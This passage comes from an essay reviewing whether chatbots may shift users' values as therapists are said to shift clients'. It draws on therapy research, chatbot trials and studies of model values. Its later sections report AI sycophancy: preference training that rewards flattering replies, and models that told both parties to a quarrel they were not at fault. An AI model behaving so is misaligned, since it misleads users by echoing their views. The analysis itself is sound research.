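Lupini studied 42 client-counsellor pairs at a training clinic with Rokeach's survey and did not detect a benefit of similarity for clients who stay in therapy. Similarity accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in outcome and dissimilarity for 4 per cent, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. But similarity in values accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in how clients rated the working relationship. The relationship in turn accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in outcome. That figure probably overstates its importance, because the outcome measure was a scale of the counsellor's effectiveness, and clients who get on well with a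 counsellor will tend to think the counsellor effective.

With 42 pairs, a predictor must account for about 9 per cent of the variation to be statistically significant, so Lupini could easily have missed a modest effect. A straight-line analysis also misses a relationship that rises and then falls, and several authors think the relationship between value similarity and outcome has that shape. Cook reported in 1966 that clients improved most often when their values were moderately similar to their counsellor's. Kelly and Strupp found much the same, and the review article *Values in Psychotherapy* (1996) concludes that similar, but not identical, values are associated with good outcomes.

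This finding and the reviewers' view that initial dissimilarity may help can both be right if a wider gap gives clients more room to move but also makes them more likely to leave. Suppose that clients who stay move a fifth of the way toward their therapist, and that 80 per cent stay when the gap is 10 points, 50 per cent when it is 25, and 20 per cent when it is 40. If those who leave are counted as not moving, the average movement among everyone who began is 1.6 points for the narrow gap, 2.5 for the middle one and 1.6 for the wide one. If improvement rises with movement, the middle group does best. More dissimilarity would then look helpful in a study whose clients all start fairly close to their therapists, and harmful in one whose clients start far away.

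A client and therapist can also get a medium similarity score by agreeing on some values and differing on others. Cheloha (1985), in *The Relationship Between Client-Therapist Mental Health Value Similarity And Psychotherapy Outcome*, gave 60 outpatients and 28 therapists a questionnaire about what they considered good or poor mental health, with eight scales that included self-acceptance, achievement and religion. The clients attended an average of 11.4 sessions. As in the study by Arizmendi and colleagues, improvement was associated with similarity on some scales and dissimilarity on others. A pair with the best combination would therefore look moderately similar overall, even if moderate similarity itself had no effect. But eight scales and several measures of improvement allow dozens of comparisons, and some will be positive by chance. Cheloha proposed using the values associated with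 improvement to match clients to therapists, which would be premature until the same associations were found in a second group.

Fogle (1988), in *Client-Therapist Interaction and Perceived Therapeutic Outcome*, found that pairs of residents and staff in a residential centre for disturbed adolescents did not work together better when their personal constructs were more alike. The 140 pairs included only ten adolescents, each paired with many members of staff, so the study is weak evidence about adolescents in general.

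### Which values moved

Rosenthal's patients changed their views on sex, aggression and authority, but not their broad interests as measured by the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey scale. This makes sense because patients in therapy talk about whether it is acceptable to be angry with their parents or sleep with someone they don't intend to marry, and rarely about the relative worth of art and economics.

The case for convergence is weaker if values are strictly defined. A view of sex before marriage is an attitude or a moral judgement, not a value. The clearest positive findings, Rosenthal's and Beutler's, are at least partly about such narrower views. The broadest measure in Rosenthal's study gave a null result.

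Kelly and Strupp's work suggests that clients change their personal goals more readily than their moral or religious values. Many clients come to therapy to rethink their goals, so a client who leaves caring less about achievement may have done what she set out to do.

The evidence on religion is mixed. In Martinez's study, convergence was associated with improvement only when counsellors judged the improvement. Kelly and Strupp thought religious values might be a basis for matching clients with therapists. Wicker cites a 1978 survey by King in which 92 per cent of evangelical Christians who had received counselling said that it had not threatened their faith. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person could come to consider religion less important without feeling that their faith was threatened.

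In a national survey of 3,992 American therapists, published in 1971 and also cited by Wicker, 87 per cent came from religious backgrounds but only 36 per cent still held to a religion. Religious clients whose values converged with those of the average therapist at the time would therefore probably have become less religious, though no study seems to have shown that this happened.

Clients can be satisfied with therapy without agreeing with their therapist on everything. In the 1978 study by Beutler, Pollack and Jobe, some clients shared their therapist's views on God and sexuality but disagreed about how safe the world is. These clients were still satisfied with their therapy.

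### Who judged the improvement

Much of the evidence links values with improvement, so its interpretation depends heavily on who judged whether clients had improved. The table lists the studies for which this is clear.

| Study | What the researchers related to improvement | Source of the improvement score | Link found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welkowitz and colleagues | Similarity of values | Therapists | Yes |
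| Martinez | Convergence in religious values | Counsellors | Yes |
| Martinez | Convergence in religious values | Clients | No |
| Beutler, Pollack and Jobe | Adoption of the therapist's values | Clients | Yes |
| Melnick | Growing resemblance to the therapist | MMPI | On two of ten scales |
| Bondy | Therapist's expression of two values | MMPI | No |
| Lupini | Similarity and dissimilarity of values | Scale of counsellor effectiveness | No |

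Therapists' own ratings give the most consistent support for a link with improvement, clients' ratings are mixed, and the MMPI gives the least support. Melnick's two significant scales are weak evidence because ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce half a false positive on average even if there were no real effects, and because the study measured resemblance in personality rather than values. Bias in therapists' ratings would produce this overall pattern, but seven results are too few to prove it, especially since the studies also differ in what they related to improvement.

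Independent evidence indicates that therapists' values affect their clinical judgement. In an experiment described by Wicker, Houts and Graham (1986) gave counsellors a client's problem and varied whether the client was religious. Religious counsellors were more inclined than non-religious ones to attribute a non-religious client's problem to the client's character, while non-religious counsellors were more inclined to do so when the client was religious. In an older study by Rosenbaum, Friedlander and Kaplan (1956), psychiatric residents rated their patients' progress, and the patients they rated as least changed were also the most religious. Welkowitz and colleagues suspected that a difference in values between these patients and their psychiatrists explained the ratings. The religious patients may really have improved less, but there is no way to tell without a rating from someone else.

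Few studies had an untreated control group, so researchers cannot say how much of the change in clients' values was due to the therapist. The studies in the table also defined closeness in four different ways, from similarity at one moment to adoption of the therapist's values, so counting them all as tests of "convergence" combines results that answer different questions.

Bondy, Fogle and Lupini all reported their null results in doctoral dissertations, while the best-known positive findings appeared in journals. Journals have long preferred positive results, so reviewers who rely mainly on journals will tend to overestimate how common convergence is.

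### Research since 2000

Since 2000, few researchers have measured clients' and therapists' values before and after treatment. Most have instead studied whether a good match between client and therapist helps. The textbook chapter *Macmillan's Culture and Values in Psychotherapy* describes a 2005 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which Asian American clients met counsellors who either shared their cultural values or did not. Clients with a matching counsellor felt better understood and formed a stronger working relationship. This is firmer evidence than a correlation because the researchers arranged the match, but it concerns how the relationship felt, not whether the clients' values changed.

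*Matching Patient and Therapist Anaclitic–Introjective Personality Configurations Matters for Psychotherapy Outcomes* (2018) compared the personalities of patients and therapists. "Anaclitic" people are concerned mainly with their relationships, and "introjective" people with defining who they are. Symptoms fell by a large amount when patient and therapist had the same orientation and by a small amount when they had opposite ones. More than twice as many patients in matched pairs as in opposite pairs improved by more than measurement error could explain. These orientations are not values, and two people who both care most about relationships may disagree about what they owe their families. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that differences are useful, although it seems to.

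The largest study, *Evaluation of a Salutogenetic Concept for Inpatient Psychosomatic Treatment*, used ratings from more than 7,000 inpatients of how far their clinic had lived up to the values it professed. Patients who gave higher ratings had a greater reduction in symptoms. With so many patients, even a weak link is easy to detect statistically, and this one was weak. The published figures imply that the ratings accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in symptom change, and about 9 per cent of the variation on a second questionnaire about how patients had changed. Patients who felt better may have rated the clinic more favourably as a result, and the study did not measure whether they had adopted its values.

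In one study, half of therapists said that their political beliefs influenced how they practised, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Clinician and client political values in culturally-competent psychotherapy*. The article suggests that shared political values may strengthen the relationship, and that a difference need not do harm if the therapist is open and respectful. Political views would be a good test of convergence because they are easy to measure and therapists seldom set out to treat them, so a change toward the therapist's politics would be hard to explain as recovery.

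The older claim now appears in general teaching. Macmillan's chapter for students states that clients tend to adopt their therapists' values, citing a 1996 publication by Worthington and colleagues. Students who read only that sentence would not learn that the early samples were small or that many of the results concern only similarity.

### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1, that clients' values move toward their therapists' values during psychotherapy, is unproven for clients in general. Researchers have mostly reported whether this movement correlated with improvement, and seldom how far the average client moved. In Rosenthal's study, the average client may not have moved at all.

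Some clients probably come to report moral views and personal goals closer to their therapist's, and this happens more among those who seem to be getting better. Rosenthal and Petoney found this pattern with different kinds of therapist, and Beutler and colleagues found it when clients did the rating. After seventy years, researchers still don't know how much of this change therapists cause, and there is hardly any evidence that clients change at all in broad value priorities like those Schwartz's questionnaire measures. The psychotherapy research is therefore a reason to look for an effect of chatbots on values, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large that effect would be.

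## How therapists influence values, and which of those causes chatbots share

Psychologists have proposed several ways therapists could change clients' values, but they have documented the change itself poorly. Some of these need only a conversation, which a chatbot can also provide, while others depend on the client coming to know and trust a particular person. Premise 2, that the causes of convergence are also present when people use chatbots for support, may therefore be true of only some causes.

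### Selective reinforcement

Reinforcement occurs when something that immediately follows a person's behaviour, such as attention or praise, makes similar behaviour more frequent. In *Therapists' Expressions of Agreement in Therapeutic Conversations With Chinese Children With ASD*, for example, the therapists' agreement served as a reinforcer for autistic children. A therapist who responds more warmly or fully to some statements than to others reinforces selectively, often without noticing.

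Suppose Nadia tells her counsellor that she has always wanted to run a team, and also that she hates letting her partner down. The counsellor asks an interested question about the team but only nods at the remark about her partner, so Nadia says more about the team. After several sessions like this, she has given many reasons for ambition and few for loyalty, and she may conclude that ambition matters more to her. Researchers have tested the early steps of this process far more than the last one, in which what she talks about changes what she values.

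Small differences in warmth can have a large effect on the conversation. Suppose Nadia stays on a subject with probability 0.8 after a warm response and 0.5 after a neutral one, and otherwise switches to the other subject. If the counsellor responds equally warmly to both, Nadia spends half her time on each. If the counsellor is warm only about ambition, Nadia eventually spends 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71 per cent, of her time on it, although the counsellor has never expressed an opinion.

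In this example, Nadia may not have learned anything. The counsellor's warm responses may only have prompted her to continue, in which case her talk would return to an even split as soon as the counsellor became even-handed. If the responses had reinforced her talk about ambition in the strict sense, she would keep talking more about it for some time afterwards. The same ambiguity affects studies of clients' dependence on their therapists. *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy* (Caracena, 1963) examined whether the way therapists respond to this dependence affects it.

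The best-known evidence comes from the sessions of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, originally called non-directive therapy. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) wanted therapists to accept whatever feelings clients expressed and to leave clients responsible for their own decisions, so he should have been among the therapists least likely to steer them. According to Bozarth, Rogers and his colleagues were also the first to study audio recordings of therapy, which allowed other psychologists to check whether he steered his clients.

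Edward Murray did so in 1956, using the published transcript of Rogers's eight interviews with a client known as Herbert Bryan. Murray sorted Bryan's statements by subject and classified Rogers's replies as mildly approving or disapproving. Over the interviews, Bryan made more of the kinds of statement that Rogers approved of, such as expressions of independence, and fewer of the kinds he disapproved of.

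Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers, reported a more formal test in 1966. He took excerpts from one of Rogers's long, successful therapies, and raters scored nine kinds of client behaviour as well as Rogers's empathy, warmth and directiveness. Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine, including insight and a way of speaking similar to his own. Four of those five changed over the course of therapy as reinforcement would predict, while three of the other four showed no change.

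Seven of Truax's nine predictions were therefore correct. If each had been a coin toss, seven or more would have been correct about 9 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The direction of influence is also unclear. A client who describes her feelings clearly is easier to understand, so her progress may have made Rogers more empathic. Murray and Truax each studied one client of the same therapist, and neither measured the client's values.

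Later researchers extended the method to more therapists. In 1960 Albert Bandura and colleagues found that clients tended to keep expressing hostility when the therapist engaged with it, and to drop it when the therapist steered away. Hartzell applied a version of Murray's method to interviews by 42 therapists, based on the view that a therapist can train clients to be independent by not engaging with their dependent statements.

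Experiments give firmer evidence of causation. In the "verbal conditioning" studies of the 1950s and 1960s, an experimenter murmured "hm-hm" after certain kinds of remark and changed both the form and the content of what people said. In *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* (2018, first published in Dutch in 1989), Eelen, Depreeuw and Van den Bergh consider these studies somewhat naive because the researchers assumed that a murmur would reinforce anyone, whoever it came from. They also point out that the studies ignored the client's influence on the therapist.

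Chatbots meet the condition for this mechanism because each reply responds to some of what the user wrote and ignores the rest. In a two-day pilot with 119 people for Google DeepMind's trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. The model had evidently been responding more fully to feelings than to other things.

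However, a chatbot that responds warmly to everything does not reinforce selectively. In Nadia's example, equal warmth, high or low, leaves her time evenly split. To move different users toward the same values, the chatbot would have to favour the same kinds of statement with everyone.

### Credibility and social influence

In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the American psychiatrist Jerome Frank compared psychotherapy with religious healing and other ways one person relieves another's distress through influence. He argued that successful therapies work largely through features they share. Each has a "myth", which explains what is wrong, and a "ritual", a procedure that follows from that explanation. Therapist and client must both believe the myth, which may or may not be true.

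The American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 2* presents a later version of this theory and describes how a therapist could influence a client's values. A distressed client turns to the therapist for relief. The therapist's explanation seems to make sense of confusing symptoms, which restores some sense of control, and the client feels better. Strong emotion also makes the client more open to new attitudes. The relief then seems to confirm the explanation and any values it contains.

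An explanation can bring relief without being right. *Psychotherapies, Part 2* describes a therapist who gave four patients the same six all-purpose interpretations, about a month apart. One was "You seem to live your life as though you are apologizing all the time." Anxiety fell after 20 of the 24 interpretations. There was no comparison remark, so we can't tell whether the content mattered or whether any attentive comment would have had the same effect. But the result suggests that patients can't judge whether an interpretation is true by how much better they feel.

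In 1968 the counselling psychologist Stanley Strong proposed that counsellors influence clients in two stages, first coming to seem expert, attractive (likeable) and trustworthy, and then using that standing to change clients' attitudes and behaviour. People do not always perceive the three qualities separately. In *Multidimensional perception of counselor behavior*, 202 people rated films of Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls on 36 scales. Strong's three dimensions appeared in the ratings of Rogers and Perls, but only two appeared in those of Ellis, whose style was much more argumentative.

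Research has concentrated on how counsellors gain credibility. Heppner and Claiborn, in *Social Influence Research in Counseling*, reviewed 56 studies, mostly from the 1980s, and found that 45 examined how people perceived counsellors rather than whether counsellors influenced anyone. Evidence of training raised ratings of expertness, as did smiling, nodding and leaning forward. Many of the studies used volunteers who watched a tape or had a brief interview, so they are weak evidence about clients who know a therapist for months.

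Real clients quickly form a good opinion of their counsellors. In one study that Heppner and Claiborn describe, clients rated their counsellors on scales from 12 to 84. The average ratings were between 71 and 73 after one session and between 74 and 76 at the end of counselling. In another study, a quarter of clients said after the first session that they "weren't quite sure yet", but they too rated the counsellor very positively. When almost everyone finds their therapist credible, credibility can hardly explain why some clients change more than others. This may be why Beutler found in 1975 that therapists' influence did not depend on how credible patients thought they were. Credibility could still be necessary for influence.

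A client who wants to get things right may consider the therapist's reasons carefully, or she may rely on a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right or that "people generally agree with people they like" (Chaiken, 1980). According to *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000), researchers traditionally assumed that the wish to be correct leads people to think about the content of a message, and so to change their private views lastingly. They assumed that agreement meant to please someone or keep up a relationship was more superficial.

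Users come to trust chatbots even though chatbots lack a therapist's credentials and body language. In the main DeepMind trial, in which people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, participants rated it as more competent and more useful with each session, and became slightly more inclined to take its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or a subject-matter expert. They had all volunteered for a week of conversations with AI, so people in general may be warier. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

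People can trust someone's knowledge without trusting their values. Nadia may believe what a chatbot tells her about salaries in the new city and still think it shouldn't tell her how much a career should matter. Knowledge and values are harder to separate when advice combines them, as in "people who put off opportunities like this often regret it". That sounds like a fact about other people, but it also treats regret over a lost opportunity as more important than regret over a damaged relationship.

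### Identification and disclosure

Identification means taking on another person's outlook because one admires them or wants to be close to them. Unlike deferring to an expert, it depends more on the relationship than on the reasons for the outlook. In therapy, it might begin when a client tells the therapist something shameful and the therapist still accepts her. She feels safer, confides more and grows attached to the therapist. Between sessions, she begins to ask herself what the therapist would think, and eventually she gives the therapist's answer as her own.

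Eelen and colleagues explain the attachment through classical conditioning, in which something neutral takes on an emotional meaning from the events that accompany it. A client who expects criticism but receives none learns to associate the therapist with safety. If she arrives upset and leaves relieved, she credits the therapist. Someone who always panics in supermarkets may stay calm when the therapist comes along, but attribute the calm to the therapist's presence. The therapist becomes a "safety signal", and the client may come to depend on therapy itself. Eelen and colleagues apply established learning principles to therapy, but say they did not base their account on research into therapy.

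There is even less evidence for the last step, from attachment to shared values. No study seems to have tested whether clients who identify with their therapist adopt the therapist's values as a result. Melnick's patients rated how much they resembled their counsellors, but those ratings could have changed because the patients felt better.

Disclosure may strengthen other causes of influence even if the client doesn't identify with the therapist. A therapist who knows about a client's quarrels, debts and regrets has more to respond to selectively, and can fit an explanation to the client's life. Disclosure also makes people closer. Social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how relationships develop, holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more about themselves, including more intimate things.

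The DeepMind trial shows that people can come to feel closer to a chatbot, and disclose more to it, within a week. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. Each participant had five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about topics such as appreciation and personal boundaries. One version remembered nothing from earlier days, one received summaries of the previous conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had completed beforehand.

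Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. It differed far less between the three versions, averaging 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile, and chance could explain these differences. Participants noticed the personalisation, so its lack of effect on closeness was not because it was too subtle.

They also described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate, again with no difference between versions. But when the researchers counted disclosures in the conversations, the number rose fastest in the memory group. People may tell a chatbot more without feeling more intimate with it.

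The comparison between versions is a proper experiment, but the trial had no control group for the rise over time, because everyone talked to a chatbot. Some of the rise might have occurred because participants got used to the daily questionnaire, or because those who disliked the chatbot dropped out. The analysis excluded the people who did not complete all five sessions, about a tenth of those who began.

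The trial did not measure whether anyone's values changed, although the first day's task asked participants which values they cared about most in close relationships. By the end, participants thought it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. In two of the three groups, all except the one whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. If this continued outside the trial, users would hear fewer views that differ from the chatbot's.

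Longer studies of AI companions also suggest that attachment can develop. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no designed personality. At first, participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companion, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they came to see the chatbot.

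That study found convergence between users' perceptions of two chatbots, not between users' values and the chatbot's. Still, the result suggests that much of the relationship comes from the user. For people who already have a companion chatbot, a generic one may come to play a similar role after about three conversations. The study can't show how quickly a newcomer would become attached.

Akbulut and colleagues also summarise two studies that followed users over time. Skjuve and others interviewed long-term Replika users, who described growing closeness and a feeling of emotional safety. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, which affected how attached they became. In that experiment, memory of earlier chats did not make the chatbot more enjoyable or improve users' wellbeing, but it did make them more likely to see it as a friend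 than as a tool.

Users often disclose things to chatbots that they would not tell another person. Hwang and colleagues attribute this partly to chatbots not getting annoyed or judging them. But this may also make a chatbot's acceptance less powerful. In Frank's theory, a therapist's acceptance helps because the therapist represents a community from which the client feels cut off. According to Eelen and colleagues, the absence of criticism has an emotional effect only if the client expected criticism. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it can't despise her therefore has less reason to feel relieved when it accepts her.

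### Values that come with the treatment

A client may also adopt values that are part of the method of therapy, whichever therapist she sees. Most talking therapies require her to examine her feelings and put them into words. If this helps, she may come to value expressing feelings openly, including at home. Similarly, a therapist who always leaves decisions to her may teach her to value autonomy. Client-centred therapy makes this emphasis explicit. Rogers held that clients have a strong drive to become mature and independent, and expected them to move in that direction if the therapist did not interfere.

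Therapists can also convey values through text. *Good job!*, a study of messages from therapists to depressed adolescents in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, found that therapists presented treatment as hard work that requires perseverance. They praised even small efforts and encouraged clients who saw no results to continue. The researchers called this theme "Persistence Wins" and another "You Make Your Luck". An adolescent could learn from such messages how to complete the treatment without any change in values, or could change values by learning that effort is admirable in general.

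If clients learn values from the treatment, they should come to resemble other therapists of the same school, as well as their own. Farson's clients did come to resemble client-centred therapists in general, although recovery alone could have had the same effect. Kelly and Strupp's finding that personal goals change more readily than moral or religious values also fits this explanation, since therapy works on goals directly. To distinguish learning from recovery, researchers could compare two treatments that relieve distress equally well but encourage different responses, such as expressing anger or accepting it quietly. The studies of convergence include no such comparison.

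Chatbots could easily share this cause, because a method is simpler to put into words than a personality. The DeepMind trial's task on boundaries, for example, suggested that participants think of a relationship in which they often feel drained. That is a sensible suggestion, but it invites a particular view of relationships. A woman who cares for her elderly father might otherwise have described her tiredness as part of being a good daughter. If the conversation about boundaries makes her feel better, she may adopt its way of weighing her own needs against his.

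*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) makes a similar argument about digital tools in general. A step-counting app makes steps stand for health, and someone who began by wanting to feel well may end up wanting to reach the daily target. With chatbots, Osler sees a risk of "narrative deference", in which people defer to the chatbot's version of their life story. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it shows how a chatbot could affect values without recommending any, by offering terms such as "growth" or "toxic" that users then use to describe their lives.

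### Where the comparison breaks down

Even when a chatbot and a therapist share a cause of influence, one may influence people more than the other because their circumstances are so different. The table shows how six of these differences affect the case for expecting similar influence.

| Difference | In therapy | With a chatbot | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Therapist and client usually plan one | No planned end | Strengthens it |
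| Availability | Usually an hour a week or less | Day and night | Strengthens it |
| Supervision | Colleagues may review the therapist's work | No clinician follows the case | Probably strengthens it |
| A life of one's own | The client can glimpse and imitate it | None, except in fiction | Weakens it |
| Leaving or switching | Possible, but often awkward | Easy | Weakens it |
| Number of people | A few dozen clients at a time | Up to millions of users per model | Neutral for each user |

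The clearest advantage chatbots have over therapists is length of exposure. Participants in the DeepMind trial each had 75 to 100 minutes of conversation in total, about as much as two therapy sessions. A daily user could have that much every week for years. But most people who seek support from chatbots don't do so daily, and someone who asks for advice twice a year has less exposure than almost any therapy client.

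A chatbot's constant availability also affects when people talk to it. A client who feels desperate on Sunday night may have to wait until Thursday to see a therapist, and by then the feeling has often passed. A chatbot user can get relief at the worst moment and will probably credit the chatbot with it. Eelen and colleagues point out that a fear doesn't fully disappear while a safety signal is present, and often returns when the signal is gone. They therefore want therapists to stress from the start that therapy is a working relationship, and to direct attention to life outside the sessions. A chatbot on a phone can be present in every situation the user fears, such as a trip to the supermarket, so she may never find out that she could have managed without it.

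A colleague who supervises a therapist can notice, for instance, that all of the therapist's clients seem to be getting divorced. Nobody supervises a chatbot's conversations with an individual user in this way. Developers can, however, examine many conversations and change the model's behaviour for everyone, as the DeepMind team did after its pilot. They can correct a common fault faster than a profession can retrain its members, but they can introduce one just as fast.

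Even therapists who never talk about themselves reveal something of how they live, because clients see how they dress, whether they wear a wedding ring and how they react when someone arrives late. A chatbot can describe patience, but users cannot watch it being patient with a difficult child or giving up a promotion for someone else. Companion apps give their chatbots invented lives, which users may imitate as people sometimes imitate characters in novels, but there seems to be no evidence on whether they do. Identification is therefore the least certain of the shared causes.

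Users who dislike a chatbot's values can close the window, start again or tell it to behave differently. Therapy clients can leave too, and in Shotland's study those whose values differed most from the therapist's tended to leave early. If chatbots are easier to leave, even more of the users whose values differ most from the chatbot's will leave before their values change. Switching to another chatbot offers less protection than it seems to, because two products may run on the same model. The study by Hwang and colleagues also suggests that people who already have an AI companion soon come to see a new chatbot in much the same way.

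The number of people who use a chatbot matters only for its effect on a population. A user is no more likely to change her mind because a million other people use the same chatbot.

### Verdict on premise 2

Premise 2 is plausible but unproven. Chatbots can respond selectively, gain users' trust, encourage disclosure and teach the habits of a treatment, and they may do some of this more often than therapists do. It is much less clear whether people identify with chatbots strongly enough to adopt their outlook.

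The premise's greater weakness is on the therapy side. Researchers have shown that a listener's responses change what people talk about and that clients quickly come to trust counsellors, but not that either process changes clients' values. The premise refers to "the causes of that movement", but nobody has established which of these processes, if any, caused it.

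## Whether chatbots express values of their own or return the user's

Chatbots can make users' values converge only if they express the same values to different users. A chatbot may have typical values of its own from training, or it may mirror each user's. If it mirrors them, heavy use would leave users' values as different as before, or more different.

### How training gives a model typical values

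A language model first learns from text that contains all sorts of moral outlooks, though rich English-speaking countries are heavily overrepresented in it relative to their population. At this stage the model can continue a sermon as readily as a self-help column, so it has no settled values.

Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and a second program learns to predict which reply they will prefer. That program scores the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model until the scores are high. Some developers also write principles for the replies to follow, as Anthropic does for Claude.

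This training can turn a modest majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer family advice that puts the user's own needs first, 40 per cent prefer advice that puts duty first, and the untrained model gives each kind half the time. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the more popular kind by

(60 / 40)^(1/β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1 the odds grow 58-fold, and the model puts the user's needs first 98 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which standard training did narrow the range of views a model expressed, and other research in which the people who supplied preferences disagreed widely across cultures.

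But raters also like replies that agree with them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined collections of these preference judgements and found that they reward flattering and accommodating replies. The same stage of training therefore gives a model both values of its own and a habit of siding with the user.

### Questionnaires put to the model

The simplest way to look for a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. A researcher asks the model to rate each portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire, repeats the request in different wordings, and compares the model's average answers with those of people in various countries.

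Rahman and colleagues cite eleven works that found commercial models' answers to be closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") populations. The works cover several theories of value, several languages and dilemmas from different cultures. In further studies, the skew persisted through paraphrase, translation and instructions to answer as a different kind of person. However, models that completed the revised Schwartz questionnaire differed from human samples. So although the models resemble WEIRD populations most, they may not resemble any population very closely.

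A Western skew might mean that the chatbot's values are already close to the American average. Users elsewhere would on average start further from the chatbot's values, so they could shift more toward them.

Instructions can greatly change a model's answers to a questionnaire. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to behave as an extrovert or an introvert, then gave it a standard personality test ten times in each role. On a five-point scale of extroversion, it averaged 5.00 as an extrovert and 1.27 as an introvert. Companion apps give their characters similar instructions, so giving a questionnaire to the underlying model may reveal little about the character a user talks to.

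It is also unclear whether a model's ratings of portraits carry over to its advice. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which the Western skew predicted how models behaved. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) doubt that tests designed for people mean much when given to a model, and studied conversations instead.

### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude label the values in each conversation, meaning the considerations that a reply endorsed, introduced or took for granted. If a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".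 Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8 per cent of the time.

The analysis produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values, but a few were very common. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent, transparency in 17.4 per cent, clarity in 16.6 per cent and thoroughness in 14.3 per cent. The users' most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 per cent. Claude therefore seems much more uniform than its users, although the method exaggerates the contrast because it included values that Claude's replies only implied, but counted users' values only when they stated them.

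Most of Claude's five most common values are standards of good work rather than values in the sense of Schwartz or Rokeach. A user who adopted Claude's concern for clarity would write more clearly but might care no more or less about security or achievement. The values Claude expressed on particular subjects are more relevant. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were especially common when people asked for relationship advice. Many people would accept both, but "healthy boundaries" belongs to a particular way of thinking about relationships, and someone who grew up believing that adult children should obey their parents may find it foreign.

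In just under two-thirds of the conversations, the user expressed some value. Claude supported the user's values in 66 per cent of these, acknowledged them neutrally in 15 per cent, and resisted them in 8 per cent. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted something harmful or unethical. In another 10 per cent, Claude "reframed" the user's values, acknowledging the concern but directing the user to another way of seeing it. Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where people look for emotional support.

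These results come from Anthropic's study of its own product, and the company has replaced the models several times since. Claude may also be more likely to identify helpfulness, because its training emphasises it.

### How far models agree with one another

The best evidence of agreement between different companies' chatbots comes from their effect on users. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the three groups' reported priorities moved in closely similar directions. All three chatbots had the same instructions, which named no values, so they probably emphasised similar considerations without being told to.

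Chinese models may express different values from American ones. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite research in which DeepSeek endorsed self-enhancement less than ChatGPT and Gemini, and Chinese models emphasized harmony more than Western ones. Huang and colleagues found noticeable differences even between versions of Claude. It is therefore implausible that all chatbots lean in a single direction, though the leading American products could plausibly agree. The world's users might converge on two or three sets of values instead of one.

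### The case for mirroring

According to the rival hypothesis, a chatbot's own values hardly matter because it mostly repeats the user's values back to them. If Nadia asks about a job offer and mentions her career, the chatbot talks about ambition. If her brother asks about the same offer but mentions his family, it talks about loyalty. Each becomes surer of what they already thought. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations would do this more accurately over time, and people who dislike a chatbot's views can switch to one that shares theirs. Each user of the same product would in effect have a different adviser, and the differences between people would become entrenched.

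Anyone can try a small version of the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot either whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question.

In a similar study of moral conflicts, Klem and Peters took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version told by the other party. They then asked 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to give only a verdict on each version. A chatbot with a consistent view of a quarrel should normally blame one side or the other. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43 per cent of the pairs when used through its website, and in 82.3 per cent when used through its API for software developers.

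Some of this may be leniency rather than partiality. The model could answer only that the writer was at fault or was not, so a fair judge who thought that neither party had done much wrong would also clear both. A model that cleared writers at random 66 per cent of the time, regardless of who was asking, would clear both parties in about 44 per cent of pairs (0.66 × 0.66). In either case, the model tells both people in the quarrel that they were not at fault.

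On most other measures, the consumer versions were more sycophantic than the developer versions. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96 per cent of 113 studies tested mainly the developer versions, so the published research may underestimate how much chatbots agree with ordinary users.

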